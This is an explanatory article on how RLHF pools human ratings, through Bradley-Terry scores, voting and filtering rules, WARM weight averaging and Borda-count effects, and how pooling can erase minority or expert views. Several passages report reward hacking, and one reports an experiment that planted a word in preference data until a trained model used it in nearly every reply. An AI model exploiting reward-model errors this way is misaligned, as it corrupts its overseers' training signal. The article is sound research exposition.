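# When averaging raters, reward models and model weights loses information that alignment needs

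## What alignment training averages, and what a mean discards

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. After this, it may continue a question with more questions as readily as it answers one. Developers then use alignment training to make the model behave as people want, for instance by following instructions, telling the truth and declining to help with serious harm. Nobody can write a complete list of rules for good behaviour, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and the most widely used methods build on that ability. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

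*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. Second, they collect judgments from raters, who are people or models standing in for people. A rater reads a prompt with two replies and picks the better one, or grades each reply on a scale. The developers use these judgments to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to predict how raters would judge new replies. Third, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, training tends towards reward hacking, in which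 the score rises because the language model exploits the reward model's errors, not because its replies improve.

No rater takes part in that last step. Whatever the raters knew or objected to can affect the language model only through the score.

Direct preference optimisation, one variant of the recipe, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that this method still assumes one hidden score per reply. AI raters now supply much of the data too. According to Lambert, academic studies find AI comparisons about as useful as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

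### The Bradley-Terry model and its single rater

A comparison is not a score, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

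Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. For each recorded comparison, training lowers $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores rank replies against each other, but no particular score separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

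The formula has a subscript for each reply and none for the rater. As Liu and colleagues put it, the model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, whoever supplies the label. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the same assumption from the side of voting theory: raters are interchangeable, and a conflict between them counts as a noisy reading of one common truth. Treating everyone's judgments as if they came from one person is pooling. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled preference among $n$ raters as the mean of their individual choice probabilities:

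$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(A \succ B)$$

A pooled preference of 80% for reply A can come from ten raters who each choose A 80% of the time, or from eight who always choose A and two who always choose B. The Bradley-Terry model fits both groups with the same score gap, $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. More comparisons of two replies may not help tell the groups apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such comparisons cannot identify the hidden types of rater behind them, and that raters would have to rank three or more replies at once.

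Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the assumption works tolerably when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable opinions on it, and use an interface that records those opinions accurately. Many tasks in which one reply is plainly better than the other probably meet those conditions, but judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support are less likely to.

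### Where many judgments become one

Developers combine judgments at four points in training:

- Labels: several raters judge the same item, and the dataset records one verdict.
- Reward scores: several reward models score the same reply, or one grader scores it on each line of a rubric (a checklist of weighted criteria), and a formula turns the numbers into one reward.
- Weights: a developer builds one model whose parameters are the mean of several separately trained models' parameters.
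- Training targets: a model trains on the answer that most of its own samples gave, or a student model learns to match the outputs of one or more teachers, a method called distillation.

Distilling many teachers into one model has become common at the largest scale. Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, each with more than ten specialist teachers, and Kimi K3, with nine.

Of the four, labels are the easiest to inspect, because some developers publish their procedure. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) holds over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five raters judge each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers discard the pair if any rater called both replies invalid. Otherwise, they keep the three judgments that agree most with each other. If those three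 lie more than 2 points apart, they discard the pair; if not, they take the mean and round it.

Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3. The procedure keeps the three 2s and records a 2, so the final label doesn't reflect the two raters who thought the other reply was much better. Wang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a large spread suggests the task was too subjective or some raters missed something important. They also credit the dataset's high agreement between raters partly to this filtering, so the agreement figure describes only the judgments that were kept. A similar filter removed about 10% of the samples from the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024).

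Other projects use simpler rules. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard practice for training reward models. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), safety checks on image generators often average three to five ratings per image into a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

### Ten raters, two replies

People use "averaging" loosely for all of these procedures. An invented example shows why that causes trouble. Suppose ten raters grade two replies from 1 to 5. Reply A gets eight 4s and two 1s, and reply B gets six 3s and four 4s.

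Both replies have a mean grade of 3.4. The variance, the mean squared distance of the grades from their mean, is 1.44 for A and 0.24 for B. A trainer who stores only the mean cannot distinguish A, which two people found terrible, from B, which everyone found passable.

A majority vote keeps only the label that most raters chose. If grades of 3 and above count as acceptable, reply A passes by eight to two and reply B by ten to none, and both go into the data as acceptable. A consensus filter keeps only the items on which every rater agreed, so it keeps B and drops A. Taking the minimum keeps only the lowest grade, which is 1 for A and 3 for B.

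| Operation | Reply A | Reply B | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 | The overall level, with every grade weighing the same | The spread of the grades |
| Majority vote | Acceptable | Acceptable | The side that most raters took | The size of the majority and the strength of the objection |
| Consensus filter | Dropped | Kept | Items without dispute | Every disputed item |
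| Minimum | 1 | 3 | The severity of the worst grade | How many raters gave it, and all higher grades |

If A's two critics had given 2 instead of 1, its mean would rise to 3.6 and A would beat B, while the vote and the filter would give the same results. The mean therefore reflects how strongly people object, which a vote cannot. But higher grades from other raters can offset those objections. If the eight admirers raised their grades from 4 to 5, A's mean would reach 4.2 with both 1s still in place.

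Suppose one of B's raters clicked 1 by mistake instead of 4. The mean falls only to 3.1, and B still passes the vote nine to one. But the consensus filter rejects B, and B's minimum drops to 1, the same as A's. The two operations most sensitive to a real warning are therefore just as sensitive to a misclick.

The filter also discards the warning about reply A along with the praise. A reward model trained on the filtered data therefore learns neither to reward nor to penalise replies like it, and later in training it has to score them by extrapolating from other replies.

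Comparisons lose even more information than grades. If the same ten people had only said which reply they preferred, the two critics would have chosen B. The other eight gave A a 4, and between four and six of them gave B a 3, so those raters would have chosen A. The rest graded the two replies equally. With ties left out, A wins by at least four to two, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of between 0.69 and 1.10, even though the two replies had the same mean grade. Because a comparison records only which reply a rater preferred, a one-point preference for A counts as much as a two- or three-point objection to it, and training moves towards the reply that two people graded 1.

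### A view, a piece of knowledge or a mistake

The dataset records the two 1s but not the reasons for them, so it doesn't show whether they deserve any weight. If reply A explains how to bring down a child's fever, the two critics might believe that a chatbot should only tell parents to see a doctor. They might also be pharmacists who noticed that the dose is wrong, or they might have read the scale upside down.

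A rater who applies a different value from most of the others holds a minority view. Such differences are common. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets and found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of these pairs that they read, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters on which raters may reasonably differ, such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

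A losing reply can still be good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one person dates to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people on every prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the raters. The sample is small, but whatever its size, a rule that keeps only the top reply treats a runner-up that most people accepted the same as one that nobody accepted.

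Minority knowledge is different, because a few raters are right about something the rest miss. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, had five disability experts check 2,400 AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Standard safety detectors had passed all of them. The experts found harmful content in 32.2% of the images in the blindness set and 37.5% in the dwarfism set, including canes used incorrectly, misrepresented Braille devices, and women and children with dwarfism wearing beards. The study tested software, not lay raters, but a majority vote would also pass an image of a cane held incorrectly if nine out of ten raters did not know how a blind person holds one.

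The minority with expert knowledge may also be the raters who think a reply is fine. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected six ratings on each of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black people, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. For most of the groups, outsiders more often saw harm in a post that members considered benign ("amplified harm") than overlooked harm that members saw ("missed harm").

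Some dissenting ratings are mistakes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns that one dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button, and cites an estimate that two raters slipping on the same item might be 100 times rarer than one. The exact ratio depends on the number of raters. If each of ten raters slips independently on 1% of items, exactly one slips on about 9% of items and exactly two on about 0.4%, so reply A's two 1s are probably not both accidents. This reasoning fails if a badly worded instruction misled both raters.

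Ghafouri and colleagues also describe raters who have no real opinion and answer because they are required to. Their answers do not reliably cancel out. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Grades alone can't separate mistakes from honest differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label whether the first sentence implies the second in each of 500 pairs, and to explain every label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the anonymized explanations, including their own. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one label counted as an error because nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation, but many valid differences remained. Earlier raters had disagreed on all 500 items, so ordinary data should contain fewer such errors. The exercise took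 each annotator about 41 hours, too long for a company to repeat for every 500 items in a large dataset.

### Four positions

So developers usually have to choose a rule without knowing which kind of minority they face. There are four main positions on what they should do.

The first is that averaging removes noise: most disagreement is error, and many judgments combined come closer to the truth than one judgment alone.

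Pooling also hides who disagreed and how strongly, so a model can score well on average while failing the same people every time.

The third is that training does need one collective decision, but another rule, such as one that protects the worst-off group, should replace the mean.

The fourth is that developers should keep judgments separate, whether as distributions, several reward models or distinct requirements, and combine them as late as possible or not at all.

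## The case that averaging removes noise and one-off errors

Defenders of averaging believe that most disagreement between raters comes from individual lapses. For example, a tired rater might skim the second half of a reply and grade it a point too high, while another takes a point off because they dislike its tone. If the defenders are right, each grade combines a shared judgment with one rater's lapse, and averaging preserves the judgment while the lapses largely cancel.

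### Why independent errors cancel

Write rater $i$'s grade as $\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the grade the reply deserves and $\varepsilon_i$ is that rater's error. Assume that the errors average zero, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent, so that knowing one rater's error is no help in guessing another's. The variances of independent errors add up, and dividing the sum of the errors by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

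$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If a single grade is typically off by 1 point, the mean of four is typically off by half a point and the mean of 16 by a quarter. Averaging also limits the harm from one careless or malicious rater, who can move the mean of ten grades on a five-point scale by at most 0.4. But correlated errors cancel only in part, and errors that all raters share don't cancel at all. If every rater scores long replies half a point too high, the mean of a thousand raters will also be half a point too high.

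The equivalent result for votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose one of two replies really is better, and each of five raters independently picks it 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

If five raters make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, the figure is 98%. But majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater does worse than a coin toss. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%.

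The rate at which raters agree doesn't show whether they are right more often than wrong. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an agreement rate of 72.6% for the raters of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Two raters who are independently right with probability $q$ agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 72.6% if $q$ is about 0.84. A majority of three such raters would be right 93% of the time. But a $q$ of about 0.16 gives the same agreement rate, and the majority would then be wrong 93% of the time.

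The higher figure is the sensible guess for most everyday tasks, since people can usually tell which of two summaries misses the main point. The guess is least reliable when the right answer requires knowledge that most raters lack, such as how a blind person holds a cane.

Noise left in the labels can make reward hacking worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used one reward model as the "true" judge and trained others on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, either clean or with random noise in 25% of the labels. Reward hacking was more pronounced with the noise. It was also more apparent with less data, which complicates the case for repeated ratings, because a developer who can afford 10,000 labels must choose between labeling 10,000 pairs once and labeling 2,000 pairs five times.

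With one label per pair, the reward model has to do the averaging itself, across similar pairs, which it can do in principle. If 90% of raters prefer reply A and someone swaps a random quarter of the labels, 70% of the labels are still for A. The Bradley-Terry score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. However, a large network trained on limited data can also memorise individual wrong labels, and WARM is a method for removing what it memorised.

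### Averaging the weights of reward models

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. When the paper appeared in January 2024, the usual way to combine reward models was a reward ensemble, in which each member scores every reply and the trainer takes the mean of the scores. Six members cost six times as much to run as one. Ramé and colleagues averaged the members' parameters instead, which leaves a single model to run:

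$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the full set of parameters from training run $i$, and $M$ is the number of runs. Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary networks would normally produce a useless model. It works here because all the runs start from one pre-trained model and stay close to it, so a model built from a weighted average of two runs' parameters is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. Averaging still helps only if the runs differ. These runs saw the comparisons in different orders, used slightly different learning rates and dropout settings, and began from checkpoints saved at different points in the earlier fine-tuning.

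The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The training data came from a public set of 123,000 posts with summaries by variants of GPT-3. In this experiment, a large model from Google's PaLM family, the predecessor of Gemini, labelled the comparisons instead of people. It read each pair of summaries in both orders, reasoned step by step and chose the better one. The reward models were much smaller members of the same family. For testing, the same large model also judged 92,000 further pairs written by different models, because a reward model in use must score text unlike its training data.

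Their most informative experiment swapped 25% of the training labels on purpose. Depending on the training run, the reward models then reproduced between about a third and just over half of the swapped labels. A model that had memorised nothing would have reproduced roughly a quarter, judging by its accuracy on unseen pairs. The researchers combined the models two at a time, once by averaging scores and once by averaging weights:

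| Data | Weight averaging compared with score averaging |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Reproduces clearly fewer of the wrong labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| Unseen pairs of the same kind | Similar or better |
| Unseen pairs from other models | More accurate |

The gap on swapped labels reached several percentage points, while the gain on pairs from other models was at most two points. Small differences in accuracy can still matter in reinforcement learning, because it searches for the replies that a reward model overrates.

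The researchers next trained language models against the different rewards and used a larger reward model to check for reward hacking. In every run, the score it gave the language model rose at first and later collapsed. With WARM, the peak was higher and the collapse came later. The best language model, trained against an average of six reward models, beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the last four reward models were less accurate.

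The PaLM labeller that supplied the training labels also judged these comparisons. The 79.4% therefore measures how often that labeller chose the language model's summaries, which is a fair test of reward hacking but not of whether people would like them. The comparison was also with a single reward model. To save compute, the only score-averaging ensemble used in training had just two members. WARM beat that ensemble when it also averaged two models, so there is some evidence from training that averaging weights works better than averaging scores, though less than the 79.4% suggests.

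### Why weight averaging forgets more than score averaging

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer toy network adapted from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023). The first layer detects features of a text, such as an invented fact or a copied sentence, and the second turns those features into a score.

For a given feature, let $f$ be 1 if a training run learned to detect it and 0 otherwise. A fraction $p$ of runs learn the feature, so the mean of $f$ over many runs is $p$. The second layer can use only what the first detects, so its setting for this feature is also $f$. Ignoring constants, the feature's influence on one run's score is the product of the two layers' settings, $f \times f$, which equals $f$ because $f$ is 0 or 1.

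A reward ensemble multiplies within each run and averages afterwards:

$$\text{mean of } (f \times f) = \text{mean of } f = p$$

Weight averaging first averages each layer over the runs, and the merged network then multiplies the averages:

$$(\text{mean of } f) \times (\text{mean of } f) = p^2$$

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Influence when averaging scores | Influence when averaging weights |
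|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Averaging scores gives the common feature 4.5 times the influence of the rare one, while averaging weights gives it about 20 times. The derivation assumes a very large number of runs, but an example with five shows why. If one run in five detects a feature, the merged first layer detects it at a fifth of full strength, and the merged second layer passes on a fifth of that.

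Each run memorises wrong labels using different features, so these features have a low $p$ and nearly vanish in the average. Features that work across the whole dataset appear in almost every run, so averaging keeps them. This matches the experiment with swapped labels, including the small drop in performance on correct training labels, because runs memorise some of those too.

Defenders of the argument accept that it applies to correct and incorrect features alike. If only one run in five learned that confident summaries often misstate numbers, merging would erase that feature as thoroughly as a memorised error. A bad habit that every run learns has a $p$ of 1 and survives merging unchanged. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on length.

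The formula is only a guide to direction, because it treats features as unrelated to each other and as either fully learned or absent. With $L$ layers the influence becomes $p^L$, so in a ten-layer network the influence of even a feature that nine in ten runs learn would drop to 0.35. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the exact conditions under which plain weight averaging provably works as an open problem.

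### Does the same effect erase minority views?

Even if weight averaging suppresses what few runs learn, it doesn't necessarily suppress what few raters believe, because $p$ describes training runs, not people. In WARM, all the runs trained on the same comparisons.

Suppose 5% of the raters behind a dataset mark down any summary that names a private individual. Because the names appear in the text, every run may learn the pattern. If so, $p$ is 1, and squaring it changes nothing. The view still has little effect on the final score, because the other 95% of raters outnumber them in the pooled data. That loss comes from pooling the raters' data, so a reward model trained alone would show it too.

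An experiment suggests that reward models can learn a pattern from a small share of the data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) mixed ordinary comparisons with some in which the preferred reply contained the word "AI" and the rejected one didn't. When 5% of the comparisons had this pattern, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies favoured the word about as strongly as in their main experiment, where the pattern was far more common. But a single word is much easier to learn than a moral view, and no group of raters in this experiment had the opposite preference.

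A view that few raters hold could still be one that few training runs learn. Its examples may be so few or so subtle that some runs learn it and others miss it. The text may also give no sign of the view. If two raters want opposite things from the same reply and the data don't record who gave which label, the less common label looks like a random error, and a run can fit it only by memorising it. Weight averaging would then remove an honest judgment for the same reason that it removes a label swapped by mistake.

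The link would be tightest if each run trained on different people's labels. Ramé and colleagues proposed this as an extension, with one reward model for each cluster of labellers, but didn't test it. They hoped it would make the models more diverse and allow personalized versions that weight the clusters unequally. With equal weights, though, the share of runs trained on a view would be the share of clusters that hold it. If the toy theory holds, a view found in one of five clusters would keep a fifth of its influence under score averaging and a twenty-fifth under weight averaging.

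Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to settle the matter. Researchers would have to plant a view among a known share of raters, count how many runs learn it, merge the runs and look for the view in the merged reward model. They would also have to repeat this with the raters mixed together and with each group in its own run.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, come closest to testing whether averaging removes one-off errors, though they averaged models rather than raters. They trained six copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each copy also learned a different planted shortcut. In one, a made-up token marked a positive review, and in another, the order of two such tokens decided the label. The average of all six copies lost almost every shortcut and classified ordinary reviews slightly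 better than the individual copies did. When two copies shared one shortcut, their average kept it with a small drop in accuracy.

A single model trained on the combined data of all six kept most of the shortcuts. Pooling the data therefore mostly preserved a rare pattern that averaging the weights mostly removed. This is the best reason to expect that averaging separate runs for separate groups of raters is riskier for minority views than one run on everyone's labels.

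In a second test, Zaman and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were common to all three. On their memorisation measure, 1.00 means no more memorisation of a text than before training, and lower values mean more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The merged model retained almost all the memorisation of the shared articles, scoring 0.24, but lost over half the memorisation of articles that only one copy was trained on, scoring about 0.66.

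*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) reports the same result with images. The networks learned to identify an object's category from a small coloured or patterned patch in a corner of the picture. When two networks had learned different patches, sensitivity to each patch fell quickly as the researchers mixed in the other network's weights, but sensitivity to a patch that both had learned survived. The loss was milder, though still present, when the second network's training continued from the first network instead of starting alongside it.

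Planted shortcuts are an imperfect stand-in for opinions. Removing them only helps, because they are useless on ordinary data, but a view that few raters hold may be worth keeping.

Federated training involves actual differences between users. Each user's data stay on that user's device, a copy of the model trains there, and a server averages the copies. Here a group's share of the users is also its share of the runs. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) describes FedBiscuit, a version that sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and trains a separate preference model for each cluster. This avoids averaging opposed preferences into one model, but *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that every user has to evaluate all the clusters' models before choosing one. Federated servers also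 average after each short round of training, and the copies then continue from the result, so a view lost in one round can return in the next. The $p^2$ rule therefore doesn't directly apply, because it describes a single merge at the end.

### What became of WARM

Google DeepMind has used the method in a released model. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of WARM among the training techniques, with the averaged reward models trained on human feedback instead of the AI labels used in the original experiment. The report doesn't compare results with and without averaging, so it doesn't show whether averaging helped. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls its post-training similar to Gemma 3's, but doesn't name WARM in the section on instruction tuning. Averaging has also spread beyond reward models. *Command A* (2025), which describes a Cohere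 language model, recommends merging models from training runs that differ only in their random seeds to reduce overfitting, though merging whole chat models raises other safety problems.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, used WARM as a baseline. Their reward model contains several parallel subnetworks, called experts. One is always active, and a router picks a few others for each piece of text. After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into one ordinary network. With four or six routed experts active during training, the merged model held up better under reinforcement learning than a WARM model made from three runs, as scored by a larger reward model. The comparison used a base model of only 1.1 billion parameters. It is little evidence against weight averaging, because the merged model is also a weighted average of parameters, taken over parts that trained together inside one model.

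Fu and Xue also argue that no such average can stop reward hacking when its members share a blind spot. Hahm and colleagues tested WARM in that situation. In their main experiment, they trained a language model to answer certain prompts with either good replies that mentioned "AI" or poor replies that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred reply contained the word in 41% of the resulting comparisons, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. Every reward model trained on these data could learn to score replies higher for containing the word.

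Training against WARM raised the share of the language model's replies that contained the planted word from about a fifth to practically all. Two other methods designed to resist reward hacking held the rate to at most 59% and 67%. But WARM also produced much better replies, which beat the starting model's more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% and 70% for the other two methods. Every run had learned both quality and the planted word, and averaging preserved them equally well.

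## The case that pooling hides who disagreed and how strongly

Even careful raters disagree, because they want different things from the same reply. If one rater always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones, neither is making a mistake that averaging could correct, but training fits one set of scores to both. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person those scores describe a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Critics of pooling argue that training serves this mythical user, whose preferences may match nobody's.

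*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the pooled preferences, with more weight on pairs that raters compared more often. If some set of scores reproduces every pooled preference, training finds it, given enough data. But when raters' preferences differ, there is usually no such set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if every rater follows their own Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe the group.

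### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Two examples are the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied, since the reward model receives only the prompt and the reply.

One paper gives the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The data doesn't show that the two groups differ in income.

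Hidden context also includes a rater's passing lapses of attention, and for such lapses Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that favours averaging. A reply's utility is its value to a particular rater, which can be written as the average across raters plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, the fitted scores rank replies by average utility, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because students differ far more in how much they value information about the grant than they would for a list of application deadlines.

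### Why the fitted scores follow Borda count

Without that condition, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn reply:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible replies, $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters choose $a$ over $b$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half.

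The proof is short. Training stops improving when a small change to any score no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r_a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for $a$ against each rival, and the right side adds up the actual ones. Training therefore adjusts the scores until the two totals match for every reply. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third reply and beats $b$ more than half the time. So $a$ has the higher predicted total, and because predicted and actual totals match, it also has the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, replies with equal scores have equal totals, so ranking by score always agrees with ranking by Borda count.

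The result that reward models follow Borda count assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of replies, and a score for each reply that can take any value. A real reward model is a neural network that tends to give similar texts similar scores, so it should follow Borda count only approximately.

One of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples shows how far the result can stray from average utility. It amounts to three groups of raters with these utilities:

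| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Of the three options A, B and C, A has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But the fitted reward ranks B first, because 90% of raters prefer B to C.

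A's supporters could change this by falsely saying they preferred C to B, which would lower B's Borda count to 0.40 and put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Leaving C out of the data would also put A first, so the ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the developer sampled. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, the top two replies swap places when a third reply's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%. More labels would not fix this, because it happens even with infinite data.

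### Breadth of support over depth

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. Shirali and colleagues give an example of this in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The long and short summaries have higher average utility, but the medium one wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each and ranks first.

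They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Average utility instead favoured "not at all likely". But the respondents were describing their own plans, not judging a chatbot's replies, and the researchers had to infer the utilities from how many people in each group gave each answer.

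Broad acceptability can be the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves caution that serving whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also never reverses a unanimous preference, because a reply that everyone prefers to another does at least as well against every rival. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this. If all raters share an objection to unsafe behaviour that outweighs any difference in their tastes, the pooled reward ranks every safe option above every unsafe one. Pooling is riskier for dangers that only some raters recognise, such as an incorrectly held cane.

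### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer reply A and the other 40% strongly prefer reply B. The first group values A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the second values A at 0 and B at 1. A's average utility is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and B's is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

With only two replies, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score. Which one wins depends on how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model:

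$$P(\text{chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the user's utilities, and $\beta$, which they call the temperature, sets how decisive people are. People often choose the reply they like less when $\beta$ is low, but almost never when it is high.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a majority user chooses A | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Chance that a minority user chooses A | 26.9% | Almost zero |
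| A's share of all comparisons | 42% | 53% |
| Reply with the higher score | B | A |

At temperature 1, the curve in the formula is close to a straight line over this range, so each user's chance of choosing A is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(u_A - u_B)$. Averaging these chances over users therefore gives about the same result as putting the users' average utilities into the formula. The approximation gives A a share of 41.5%, close to the true 42%. People who feel strongly choose more consistently, so their comparisons shift the overall share more.

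At temperature 20, the curve is nearly flat at both ends. A minority user chooses B almost every time and would still do so if B were worth only half as much, so a stronger preference can no longer add to B's share. The majority's small preference now produces a fairly consistent choice of A. A overtakes B at a temperature of about 16. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, A would win 60% of comparisons, however much the minority needed B.

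This complicates the case for removing noise. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a developer asked each user the same question many times and kept only their most common answer. The data would show each user's true preference more clearly, but the trained model would switch from B to A, because the inconsistency in users' answers was the only sign of how weak the majority's preference was.

If raters always choose the option they prefer, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, half the raters gain 3 units of utility from getting B instead of A and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so any method must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.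 The problem remains when raters sometimes choose the option they like less, if each rater supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which a minority with strong preferences offsets a majority with mild ones, so that every pair splits 50–50, and they calculate how much average utility a developer can lose as a result.

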